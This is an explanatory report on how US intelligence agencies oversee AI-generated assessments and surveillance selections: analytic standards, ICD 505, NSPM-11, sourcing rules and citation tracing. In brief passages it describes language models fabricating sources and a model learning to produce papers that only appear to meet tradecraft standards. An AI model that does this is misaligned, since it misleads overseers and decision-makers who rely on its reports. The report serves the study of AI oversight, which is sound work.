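# Overseeing AI-Generated Judgments in Intelligence Analysis and Surveillance

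## What do intelligence agencies ask AI to judge, and what standards apply?

Intelligence analysis turns secret and public information into judgments that political leaders and military commanders can act on. In the United States, the intelligence community consists of eighteen agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Since 2007 they have shared written standards for describing sources, expressing doubt and testing conclusions. Agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work. Models translate and summarise reports, draft text, and pick out people, objects and messages for a closer look. An AI-generated judgment is any conclusion that a model produces or substantially shapes. The standards, and most of the courts, committees and watchdogs around them, developed when humans made the judgments, and it is still unclear how well they apply to machine output.

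### The CIA's disclosure of April 2026

On 9 April 2026, Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, announced in a speech in Washington that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He said more than 300 CIA projects used AI in 2025. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reports that he also described plans to give analysts AI "coworkers" inside their existing software to "draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards". Key judgments are the main conclusions at the front of an assessment, and tradecraft standards are the profession's rules for sourcing and reasoning. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

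That is a bigger role than Ewbank (2024), a former head of the CIA's digital directorate, described two years earlier. Ewbank's examples were triage, translation and transcription, which all come before analysis itself. Ellis insisted that the new tools "won't do the thinking" for analysts. It is hard to tell exactly what counts as doing the thinking, since the first draft of a conclusion determines much of what the next person will consider.

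Ellis did promise that people would stay involved. Simple News Channel's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), a repost of Politico's story, quotes his pledge that "human beings are the ones making key decisions". His superior, John Ratcliffe, made the same point in June, saying that "only people can decide which path to follow" in a speech the CIA published as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026). Ratcliffe also said the CIA would take "smart risks" and correct course as it went, because no approach is risk-free. These statements of intent leave open who reads a machine's draft, what evidence they have, and how much time they get.

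The CIA did not disclose the report's subject, its readers, or how anyone checked it. The amount of human involvement is also unclear. Semafor titled its article *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), and Politico called the report "autonomous". But the event's host, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on technology and national security, called it "AI-assisted" in its summary, *AI+Intelligence Summit*. One attendee's blog post, Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026), links the report to the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that runs spies. Nothing else corroborates this link, but if it is right, the machine may have written up collected information rather than an analytic assessment, and the analytic standards cover only assessments.

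The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, was circulating products made entirely by machine before the CIA's report. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the NGA's director, revealed this in June 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, each product is labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The label also shows whether a machine interpreted the image, sent out the product, or both. Whitworth wanted commanders and the president to know this so that they could ask further questions. The CIA has not announced a comparable label for its report.

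### Assessments and selections

A model can mark aircraft on a runway in a satellite image or write a paper on a government's intentions. Both outputs are machine judgments, but they need different checks. An *assessment* is a claim about events, such as "the ceasefire will probably hold." A *selection* singles out a person, an object or a communication for attention, as in "this phone belongs to a courier."

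An assessment normally arrives as prose, with an argument that a sceptical reader can challenge, but a selection often arrives as a flag or a score, one of thousands, and gives the analyst little to challenge. The person it concerns may never learn of it. A wrong assessment misleads a government, while a wrong selection can put a particular person under surveillance, and a missed one can let a real courier go unnoticed. NGA's Maven software is an official example of selection. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes it as locating objects in imagery and directing analysts to abnormal activity in near real time.

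Agencies use two kinds of software for most of these judgments. The first, a *classifier*, sorts inputs into categories. Engineers train it on labeled examples, such as images with and without a missile launcher, and it then labels each new image, usually with a score. Someone has to choose the score at which the system raises a flag. Lowering that threshold reduces misses but produces more false alarms. NGA likens such task-specific systems to "sophisticated calculators or pattern matchers".

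A *language model* produces text. Developers train it largely to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. It can summarise a hundred cables or draft a page in the style of an intelligence assessment. It can also produce a *fabricated answer*, a statement with no basis in the material it received, such as a meeting that never took place or a report that does not exist. The same process generates true and false sentences, so a fabrication can read as smoothly as a fact. A classifier can mislabel a farmer's truck, but it cannot invent a source in this way.

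Agencies don't always use the same kind of tool for the same kind of task. An agency can ask a language model to flag suspicious messages, and a classifier's count of vehicles can end up in an assessment of a country's war plans. Errors become hard to see when one judgment is built on another in this way. Suppose a system wrongly marks a phone as a courier's, an analyst treats the label as established, and a language model then summarises the analyst's file. A minister who reads in the summary that "a courier travelled to the border" cannot tell from that sentence that the only evidence for the courier was a score in a database.

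### From raw report to finished intelligence

Martin's *AI and expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal, describes intelligence as delegation. Decision-makers cannot watch a foreign cabinet meeting or inspect a missile site themselves, so they hand over both the sensing and the sense-making to an intelligence service. Collection is the sensing. A case officer meets a source, an antenna picks up a call, or a satellite takes a picture, and someone writes down what came in. The result is a raw report, which may be false, and the source may have a motive to lie.

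An analyst then compares the raw report with others on the same subject, considers how the source could know this, looks for evidence against it, and writes a judgment. Reviewers question the draft, and colleagues in other offices or agencies may dispute it. Policymakers finally receive *finished intelligence*, which is evaluated analysis written for decision-makers. Agencies can use AI at any of these steps, and an early translation error can do as much damage as a bad sentence in the final product.

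The source material is also worse than what most writing assistants have to work with. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), another article in the CIA's journal, cautioned that generative AI does best with ample, reliable sources, whereas questions worth an intelligence analyst's time come with incomplete and often contradictory fragments. Although models have improved a great deal since 2024 and some of the article's pessimism about them is surely out of date, its point about evidence still holds. A better model can read the fragments faster and perhaps more shrewdly, but it cannot supply information that nobody collected.

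### The Iraq estimate

Human analysts badly misjudged Iraq's weapons programmes in the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of assessment that the US intelligence community produces. It concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had a bigger biological weapons capability than before the 1991 Gulf War, and had resumed making chemical weapons. Investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found these judgments almost entirely wrong.

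Two inquiries asked why, the first by the Senate Intelligence Committee. Its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) recounts that staff began with about 15,000 pages of assessments and underlying source reporting, and checked whether the reporting supported the assessments. Where it did not, they asked the agencies for more information. They then asked for anything that contradicted the assessments. They also interviewed over 200 people. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) quotes the central finding, that the estimate's judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting". The committee could reach that finding only because it could trace each conclusion back to the reports beneath it. However, the White House refused to hand over the president's daily briefs, so the committee could not fully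 determine what policymakers had received.

In 2005, a presidential commission on weapons of mass destruction reached a harsher verdict. Its *Report to the President of the United States* found that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgments. The commission traced much of the biological weapons case to a source code-named Curveball. No American intelligence officer had met him, and several professionals had serious doubts about his reliability. The estimate did not make clear how much of the case depended on him. Before Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the United Nations in February 2003, CIA officials also failed to pass on new information that cast further doubt on him.

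Assumptions did as much harm as bad sources. Analysts had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 and were determined not to repeat the mistake. Their working hypothesis that Saddam Hussein was hiding weapons was reasonable at first, but over the years they came to treat it as a nearly unrebuttable conclusion. They accepted weak evidence for it and explained away evidence against it. Hardly anyone seems to have asked whether Saddam was bluffing. Repetition in the daily briefs made matters worse by giving the impression of many corroborating reports when there were very few sources.

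The estimate did include some hedges. A heading in the Senate report quotes the estimate's line on chemical weapons, which begins "Although we have little specific information" and then gives a probable stockpile of at least 100 metric tons. Readers were likely to remember the number. One of the estimate's main drafters later told the commission that it still deserved an "A". The commissioners took this to mean that the estimate had met the standards of the day, and said that this was the problem.

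These failures did not require AI, but a language model that drafts from the same files could plausibly repeat them, especially the mistake of making ten reports from one source look like reports from ten sources.

### The standards that followed

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004, after the Senate inquiry and the investigation of the September 11 attacks, and a few months before the presidential commission reported. The act created a Director of National Intelligence to lead the agencies. It also required the director's office, ODNI, to put someone in charge of ensuring that finished intelligence was timely, objective, independent of politics, drawn from all available sources and faithful to proper tradecraft. ODNI turned that list into standards in 2007 and revised them in 2015. They form Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203,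 whose text is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Every analytic product must meet five analytic standards:

1. **Objective:** analysts know their own assumptions and weigh contrary information.
2. **Independent of political consideration:** no agenda or policy preference shapes the judgment.
3. **Timely:** the analysis arrives while its readers can still act on it.
4. **Based on all available sources:** analysts use all relevant information and address critical gaps.
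5. **Consistent with tradecraft:** the product follows the nine tradecraft standards.

The nine tradecraft standards are more concrete:

1. **Sources:** describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods.
2. **Uncertainty:** express and explain the doubt around major judgments, using words with fixed probability ranges.
3. **Distinctions:** keep intelligence apart from assumptions and judgments.
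4. **Alternatives:** identify and assess plausible rival hypotheses.
5. **Relevance:** address what matters to the reader and what follows from it.
6. **Argument:** state a clear main message and reason for it logically.
7. **Change:** explain how a judgment differs from, or agrees with, earlier ones.
8. **Accuracy:** make the most accurate judgment that the information allows, without dodging hard calls.
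9. **Visuals:** use charts, maps and images where they help.

These standards seem to respond to the intelligence failures on Iraq. The standard on sources addresses the reliance on Curveball, and the standard on distinctions addresses assumptions that analysts had come to treat as fact. An analyst who took the standard on alternatives seriously would have had to consider that Iraq was bluffing.

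ICD 203 applies to the product regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote it, and makes the head of each agency responsible for compliance. An AI-written assessment issued as finished intelligence therefore has to meet all of the standards. Much of the wording, however, assumes a human author. The confidence expressed in a product is "the analyst's confidence", and under the accuracy standard, readers should receive the message the analyst intended to send. When a model drafts an assessment and a human approves it, it is not obvious whose intention the message reflects, unless the human has worked through the evidence and made the judgment their own. Newer rules, chiefly ICD 505 of January 2025 and the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 of June 2026, address AI directly but supplement these standards without changing them.

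An older problem is that the standards mostly govern how analysts reason and write, and good practice does not guarantee a true conclusion. The Senate Intelligence Committee noted that an analyst can do meticulous work and be completely wrong, or careless work and be right. A "coworker" that compares drafts with tradecraft standards could help spot a missing source description or an absent alternative, but the comparison would not show whether a source description is true. A model that has learned the form of a compliant paper may also be good at producing one that only looks sound.

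### Who checks what

ICD 203 covers written analysis and has little bearing on a flag in a surveillance database. Selections fall mainly under surveillance law, most importantly Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. The agencies also collect messages that Americans exchange with those targets.

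Several bodies share oversight, including the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which works mostly in secret, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency within the executive branch.

| Who | What they check | Mainly which judgments | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A draft's evidence, reasoning and wording, or whether a flag deserves action | Both | Before anyone relies on it |
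| Product evaluators, in each agency and at ODNI | Finished analysis, against ICD 203 | Assessments | Usually after publication |
| Inspector general | Misconduct, waste and breaches of rules inside an agency | Both | Usually afterwards |
| FISC | Surveillance applications, and the procedures for Section 702 | Selections | Before approval, and when the government reports violations |
| Congress | Agencies' conduct, budgets and legal powers | Both | Throughout, often after a failure |
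| PCLOB | Effects of counterterrorism programmes on privacy and civil liberties | Selections | Mostly while a programme runs |

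## Which rules govern AI inside US intelligence agencies now?

Alongside ICD 203, the rules for AI come in three layers. A statute, 50 U.S.C. 3334m, directs the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) to set AI policies for the agencies and leaves most of their content to the director. The second layer is presidential policy, which has been the memorandum NSPM-11 since June 2026. The DNI's own directive, ICD 505, ranks below both and contains most of the detail on machine judgments. But ICD 505 takes its strictest safeguards from documents that NSPM-11 rescinded, and by early December 2026 there was no public sign of a replacement.

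### What ICD 505 requires

Avril Haines, President Biden's DNI, signed the directive on 17 January 2025, three days before he left office. The published copy, ODNI's *ICD 505, Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens with a technical amendment that reflects President Trump's first executive orders, chiefly those against diversity programmes.

Under clause D.6.a, staff "remain responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" that they derive with AI. Clause D.6.b.2 requires that they be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace the AI's findings when appropriate. It does not require them to check those findings, so an agency could comply by using software that lets analysts overrule a flag, even if they hardly ever do. Experiments are needed to measure how often people catch a machine's mistakes. D.6.a also does not identify who is accountable when no analyst directed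 the work, as with the CIA's report of April 2026. Presumably it is whoever approved the report.

Clause D.6.b requires agencies to inform recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI has "produced or substantially influenced" the data they receive. Agencies may omit this notice if operational needs, the protection of sources and methods, or security prevent it. NGA's "machine-generated" label seems to be the kind of notice intended. However, the directive does not define substantial influence. Drafting the key judgments surely qualifies and correcting the spelling surely does not, but selecting the twenty reports, out of two thousand, that the analyst then read is harder to classify. The clause also does not require an agency to record its use of an exception, so a reader who sees no label cannot conclude that people did the work alone.

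Clause D.7.c requires agencies, "when relevant", to design and deploy AI so that staff can meet the older standards in ICD 203 and in ICD 206, which covers citing and describing sources. (A separate standard, ICS 206-01, covers citation in more detail.) Staff are responsible for complying, and the tool only has to make compliance possible. For example, an analyst cannot describe the sources behind a summary if the software does not show which reports it used. "When relevant" probably means when the output feeds written analysis, so a system that flags phone numbers would usually fall outside the clause.

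The accountability clauses in D.4 require each agency to audit its own AI for performance and compliance, at intervals it chooses, and its own staff must be able to verify the results. D.4 also provides for a registry of AI models that the whole intelligence community can search. An inspector could use the registry to learn that an agency runs a particular model, but it would not by itself show which model produced a given assessment or flag.

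Clause D.3.e requires impact assessments, and D.5.b requires a community-wide framework for managing AI risk. An agency may waive one of the framework's minimum practices if it reports the waiver within three days to the community's chief AI officer, who then makes it available to ODNI's civil liberties officer (D.5.b.2). These are the clauses that rely on NSM-25 (Biden's memorandum on AI in national security) and its companion framework. D.3.e requires assessments "consistent with" the two documents, and D.5.b requires the risk framework to incorporate "at a minimum" their restrictions and practices.

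Finally, the directive exempts AI that anyone can use for free, if the agency uses it lawfully, on the same terms as the public and without modifying it. The labelling, audit and accountability clauses therefore do not cover an analyst who asks a free chatbot about a foreign election, although ICD 203 still applies to whatever the analyst publishes. Only D.5.b still applies to exempt AI, and its minimum content comes from the rescinded documents.

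### The statute behind the directive

ICD 505 cites as its statutory basis section 6702 of the intelligence authorisation act for fiscal 2023, now 50 U.S.C. 3334m (current text on Congress.wiki). Congress gave the DNI until 22 December 2024 to establish AI policies, and Haines signed ICD 505 less than four weeks after that deadline. The policies must set minimum guidelines for evaluating models, including how to audit them and when to retrain or retire them. They must also be consistent with the intelligence community's published principles of AI ethics or any successor principles, and the DNI must review the policies every year.

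The statute also calls for testing standards proportionate to risk. Its examples of common uses are machine translation, object detection and object recognition, tasks where testers can compare the output with a known answer. The examples do not include analytic judgment. Testers cannot check a forecast of whether a government will fall next year, for example, at the time of the test.

Congress added to these duties in December 2025. One amendment, archived in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), requires every agency head to track how well AI performs, including its fairness, lawfulness and trustworthiness. The full act, the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), also bans the Chinese model DeepSeek from intelligence systems. The amended statute applies the DNI's policies, as far as possible, to public models that agencies host in classified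 environments, which limits how broadly the exemption for public tools can be read.

A president cannot repeal any of this by memorandum. But the statute does not require an agency to tell readers that it used AI, or to have a person approve an AI-written assessment. Protections of that kind come from the directive, which a DNI can change by signing an amendment.

### What the former framework required

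The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), the companion to NSM-25, was much more specific and prohibited some uses outright. Agencies could not profile or track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights. They also could not disseminate analysis based solely on AI output unless they clearly warned readers that it was.

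The framework also had a category of *high-impact* uses, which agencies could pursue only with extra safeguards. It presumed a use to be high-impact if AI controlled or significantly influenced certain activities. For selections, these included classifying a person as a known or suspected terrorist, or another national security threat, to inform decisions that could affect their safety, liberty, job or immigration status. For assessments, they included using AI as the sole means of producing and disseminating finished intelligence.

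Suppose an agency wanted a model to score phone users as likely couriers for a terrorist group. From April 2025, it would first have had to write down the model's purpose, expected benefit and possible failures, and drop the project if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks. It would have had to check the quality of the data, test the model under realistic conditions and look for bias. Where practicable, reviewers who had not helped build the model would have evaluated it. The agency would have had to train the operators, guard against automation bias (people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt), and make specific people accountable for decisions. After launch, it would have had to keep monitoring the model and hold periodic human reviews.

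An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for up to a year and could renew the waiver. The officer first had to find in writing that following the practice would increase risks to people's safety, privacy or liberties, unacceptably impede critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer could not delegate this power. Each year the DNI had to publish the number of waivers in the intelligence community.

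The framework's terms "solely" and "sole means" were narrow, and an agency could arguably avoid both by having an analyst lightly edit a machine's draft. A broader definition covered AI that served as a principal basis for decisions with significant risks, but an agency first had to decide that its use met that definition.

The framework was still in force in April 2026, when the CIA disclosed its AI-generated report. If the CIA had disseminated the report as finished intelligence with AI as its only author, the framework would have required a warning to readers and the high-impact safeguards. The CIA has not disclosed whether it treated the report that way.

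### NSPM-11 and the gap it opened

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets out four pillars:

1. **Adoption:** agencies remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff without delay.
2. **Adaptation:** they use commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and customise or build their own where commercial products do not fit.
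3. **Assurance:** they test AI and make sure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. No company may be able to switch off, degrade or materially alter a system that the government depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.
4. **Accountability:** commanders and agency heads answer for the lawful use of AI.

The fourth pillar also prohibits developing or using AI to suppress free speech, "embed ideological bias", or conduct unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. The surveillance ban adds little, since agencies were already barred from unlawful surveillance. The ban on ideological bias overlaps with ICD 203's requirement of independence from political considerations, but the memorandum does not define such bias or provide a test for it. An official who disliked a model's conclusion could call it biased, and an analyst would find little in the text to help dispute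 that.

Section 3(f) then rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the companion framework. ICD 505 probably survives, although it could count as associated guidance because its text describes it as advancing NSM-25's goals. ICD 505's legal authority comes from the National Security Act, section 6702 and Executive Order 12333, none of which NSPM-11 repeals. The memorandum also requires agency heads to update their existing policies once new guidance arrives, which would make little sense if those policies had already lapsed.

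The public lists of directives also support this, though only weakly. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* includes ICD 505, but on an archived site that may not reflect later changes. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) keeps an independent list, which gives the version of 17 January 2025 and no later one. The only publicly available amendment is the technical one, so ICD 505 is probably still in force and still refers to the rescinded documents.

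It is unclear what those references now require. If the community's chief AI officer had already copied the old practices into a separate risk framework, agencies may still be following that framework, unless it also counts as "associated guidance". If the officer had not, D.5.b refers to rules that no longer exist. Agencies can still keep the old safeguards voluntarily, and NSPM-11 does not stop them from doing impact assessments. But an official under pressure to deploy a tool quickly can now reasonably argue that the old requirements no longer apply.

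| | Framework of October 2024 (rescinded) | ICD 505 (probably in force) | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis by AI alone | Banned without a warning; high-impact if finished intelligence | Notice to recipients, with exceptions | No specific rule |
| Human responsibility | Clear accountability and oversight for high-impact uses | Staff accountable and able to reject findings | Commanders and agency heads accountable |
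| Testing | Realistic tests before use, independent where practicable | Continuing or periodic tests, and audits by the agency | Testing required; standard methods due by 3 October 2026 |
| Waivers of safeguards | Up to a year, renewable, with a public yearly count | Reported to the chief AI officer within three days | None; its waivers concern supplier contracts |

NSPM-11 provides for a replacement: it gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the Office of Management and Budget 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems. The policy should match the rules for ordinary government systems as far as is appropriate. The committee's background is in computer security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which sets out how the committee works, is about protecting these systems from attack,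 so a policy the committee helps write could easily focus more on whether a model is secure than on whether its judgments are sound.

No such policy seems to have become public in the three months since the deadline. A classified annex was due on the same day, and it could exist without any outsider knowing. Under ICD 505, more ordinary records also stay inside the intelligence community. Waivers go to officials there, only the agencies can see the model registry, and the civil liberties officer's annual report goes to the DNI. The framework required a yearly public count of waivers, but that requirement appears to have ended with the framework. The count would have been only a number, but a jump from two waivers to two hundred would have given outsiders a reason to ask questions.

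### Arguments for and against the change

NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and for dangerous dependence on single vendors. Its supporters can point out that slow approval also does harm, because analysts with an outdated model miss things that a better one would find, and some will be tempted to use a public tool instead. The memorandum orders faster purchasing from several suppliers to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff.

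The rule on reliable supply should also help oversight, because an agency's test results hold only for the version of the model it tested. If a supplier changed the model without notice, the agency would be relying on a system it had not evaluated. Having several suppliers also helps because the agency can check one model's answer against another's, although each additional model needs testing.

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, contains separate essays on the memorandum by Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz. Nguyen, formerly the first chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), says the government is learning to manage technology that it did not build and cannot easily give up. He reads the memorandum as requiring both speed and safeguards, and using contracts to enforce them. Horowitz,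 a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change, a judgment that carries some weight because he helped write the Biden-era policies.

Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, told Breaking Defense that he also saw no dramatic break, but he warned that speed without proper testing is "a catastrophe waiting to happen" (*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*).

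The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, is much more critical. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum professes to respect rights while removing the only concrete instructions for protecting them. The old framework listed prohibited and high-impact uses and set minimum practices, and NSPM-11 has no equivalent. EPIC also objects to the phrase "American citizens" in the privacy passages, because constitutional and privacy protections cover many noncitizens. The wording cannot take away anyone's legal rights, and the memorandum requires agencies to follow applicable law, but the wording could still affect which errors agencies look for.

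EPIC is right about the procedures, but Horowitz's claim of continuity is more accurate about the principles. Both administrations endorsed testing and human accountability, but only the framework listed steps that an inspector could check. The loss is smaller than it would have been with enforceable rules, because both documents state that they create no rights enforceable in court. A person wrongly flagged by a model could not have sued under either.

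Horowitz also worries that a system of human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances, and he questions whether anyone trusts this White House to do so. Nguyen wants Congress to write the main safeguards into law. One bill that could carry them is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the committee reported about two weeks before NSPM-11. It has a section on improving the agencies' AI policies and another on AI that supports targeting.

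### Can a supplier refuse surveillance work?

A supplier's contract can restrict what an agency does with a model even where the law does not. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, directed that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and it refused on 26 February.

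On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical and within 180 days, by 2 September. The NSA and several other intelligence agencies are part of the Pentagon. But according to Breaking Defense, the NSA was still using Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in June, reportedly under an exception.

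The Pentagon said it needed the models for all lawful purposes. NSPM-11 takes a similar approach, placing responsibility in the constitutional chain of command and denying companies the power to interrupt a system in use. Anthropic wanted assurances that its models would not be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It challenged the government's action as arbitrary, beyond the department's authority and unconstitutional (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

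The practical disagreement about surveillance is over lawful activity that Anthropic would refuse to support. This might include using a model to comb through commercially available data on millions of Americans. A ban on "unlawful" surveillance does not settle the disagreement, because it does not cover such uses.

The company sued in two courts because the government had relied on two legal designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk of the kind the law covers. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, and Anthropic said it was considering further review. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, also criticised the ruling.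 Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

NSPM-11 orders the DNI, as far as the law permits, to end contracts for intelligence systems with any company, including a subcontractor, that repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that the effect will depend on the clauses officials write into contracts.

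Supplier limits were always an unreliable check on surveillance. They depend on what a company can negotiate, and a company may not be able to see how a classified customer uses its model. Even so, removing them leaves one fewer party able to refuse an agency. Nguyen points out that the dispute never resolved whether the lab, the executive, the courts or Congress should set the limits. He thinks Congress should.

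### The DNI's second job

In October 2026 Trump also put the DNI, Jay Clayton, in charge of AI policy at the White House. *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026) reports that Clayton will lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's engagement with AI. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

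The appointment could help to close the gap in ICD 505, because Clayton can amend the directive himself and has better access than most to the White House officials responsible for the replacement policy. But the civil liberties officer's annual report on AI oversight also goes to the DNI, so a finding that agencies were adopting AI too quickly would go to the person who runs the president's AI programme.

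## Can an AI-written judgment be traced to its sources?

Citations show what evidence a judgment rests on, and the rules for them predate ICD 505. The notice that ICD 505 requires when AI has shaped a product does not identify that evidence. AI tools now easily produce correctly formatted citations. It is harder to establish whether the cited reports support the text, and harder still to know whether the tool found the right reports.

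### What ICD 206 requires

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206, January 2015) covers the types of analytic product that agencies have placed on a central list. Analysts must add a numbered endnote whenever they name a source in the text, and whenever a judgment, estimate, alternative hypothesis or confidence level depends on a source. Each note includes the source's originator, date and classification, and an identifier that lets a cleared reader find it. The note should lead to the most original source that has the information in a usable form, so an analyst should normally cite the raw report rather than a later paper that quotes it.

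Each cited source also needs a *source descriptor*, a short account of what makes the source more or less credible. It might cover the source's access to the information, its motives and possible bias, or the chance that someone is using it to deceive. The descriptor for an intelligence report must come from the report itself, and an analyst who changes it substantially must say so and explain why. A language model that turned "second-hand, from a source with a grudge" into "a well-placed source" would break this rule.

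A *source summary statement* assesses the evidence as a whole, including which sources matter most to the key judgments, which ones corroborate or contradict each other, and where the evidence is thin. ICD 206 strongly encourages these statements but does not require them. This is unfortunate, because they are the part that a reader in a hurry is most likely to use.

The directive covers the sources an analyst used. It tells agencies to avoid exhaustive lists and rules out optional references that only show how widely the analyst searched. That was sensible when the alternative was ten pages of endnotes, but it means a finished product does not show which reports a machine left out.

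ICD 206 also covers only products that an agency's analytic component creates, that the agency reviews or validates, and that go to readers outside the agency. The directive probably did not apply to the CIA's AI-generated report if the Directorate of Operations produced the report. In a crisis, an agency may publish a product without full sourcing and reissue it with full sourcing within 30 days. Software that attaches citations automatically should make that exception less necessary.

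### How analysts cite an AI

ODNI issued a more detailed standard, ICS 206-01, on 2 December 2024. It covers public and commercial information and *open-source intelligence* (OSINT), intelligence derived only from such information. According to Federal News Network, the standard replaced a 2017 document that was not public. Pangea Research writes in its guide to the standard that the 2017 version did not mention AI and the new one set the first citation rules for machine learning, computer vision and generative AI.

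The standard treats an AI tool as a source whose reliability the reader needs to assess. Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a checklist for practitioners, lists four things that analysts must document:

1. the name of the tool or system
2. measures of its performance, such as precision (the share of its flags that are right) and recall (the share of real cases that it finds)
3. the origin of its training data
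4. the model version and relevant parameters, meaning settings that affect the output

In addition to these, there is a source descriptor. *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, Mason's article for the software company Babel Street, reproduces the standard's sample descriptor for generative AI. It names an invented "TalkXYZ platform" and gives the whole prompt, which asks for a formal report on Beijing and its history with citations from *National Geographic*. The descriptor shows what the analyst asked for, but not whether the magazine published what the tool attributed to it.

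An invented citation that combines the general fields of ICD 206 with the ones for AI might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Classification | Unclassified |
| Originator and tool | Agency open-source centre, using "PressReader" |
| Identifier, title and date | OS-0417, "Port Kessa: press summary", 9 May 2026 |
| Version and settings | Version 4.1, default settings |
| Performance | Reviewers found no factual error in 91 of 100 test summaries |
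| Training data | Public web text up to December 2025 |
| Source descriptor | Summary of 14 local press articles, 11 of which repeat one news agency's story. Prompt: "Summarise reports of military movements at Port Kessa since 1 May." |

These fields suit a classifier better than a language model. If a system finds aircraft in images, its precision and recall help predict how it will do on the next image. A score of "91 of 100" is a much weaker guide to a particular summary, which may be on an unusually hard subject. Pangea Research compares a model's training data to a human source's access. The comparison is limited because a case officer can ask a human source how they know a particular fact, while describing the training data as "public web text" doesn't explain where a particular sentence came from.

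The standard also covers only open-source material, though it applies wherever analysts use that material, including in products that draw on all kinds of sources, MeriTalk reports. A model that summarises classified cables from human sources therefore seems to fall outside it, unless open-source material is involved. ICD 206 still applies to those summaries, and directs agencies to notify ODNI of new kinds of source that do not fit its fields. In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, Jason Barrett, ODNI's head of open-source work, said the standard was the first of several updates. His colleague Chris Rasmussen said it would let analysts cite a machine's "inferences or judgments or scores" and how the machine determined them. An equivalent for classified sources would be an obvious next update.

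### From a query to a cited sentence

A language model can answer from what it absorbed in training, but an agency that wants citations will usually connect it to a *retrieval system*, software that searches a store of documents and hands the results to the model. Suppose an analyst asks, "Has Country A moved air defences to Port Kessa?" The tool replies, "Two air-defence batteries reached Port Kessa in early May, probably to protect an arms shipment", with a numbered note at the end. It got there in four steps:

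1. **Query:** the software converts the question into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It has already done this for every passage in the store.
2. **Retrieval:** it measures how close the question's embedding is to each passage's, and picks the closest passages, perhaps ten. Many systems also match keywords.
3. **Draft:** the model receives the question and the ten passages, and writes an answer.
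4. **Citation:** the model inserts note numbers as it writes, or a separate program looks afterwards for a passage that matches each sentence.

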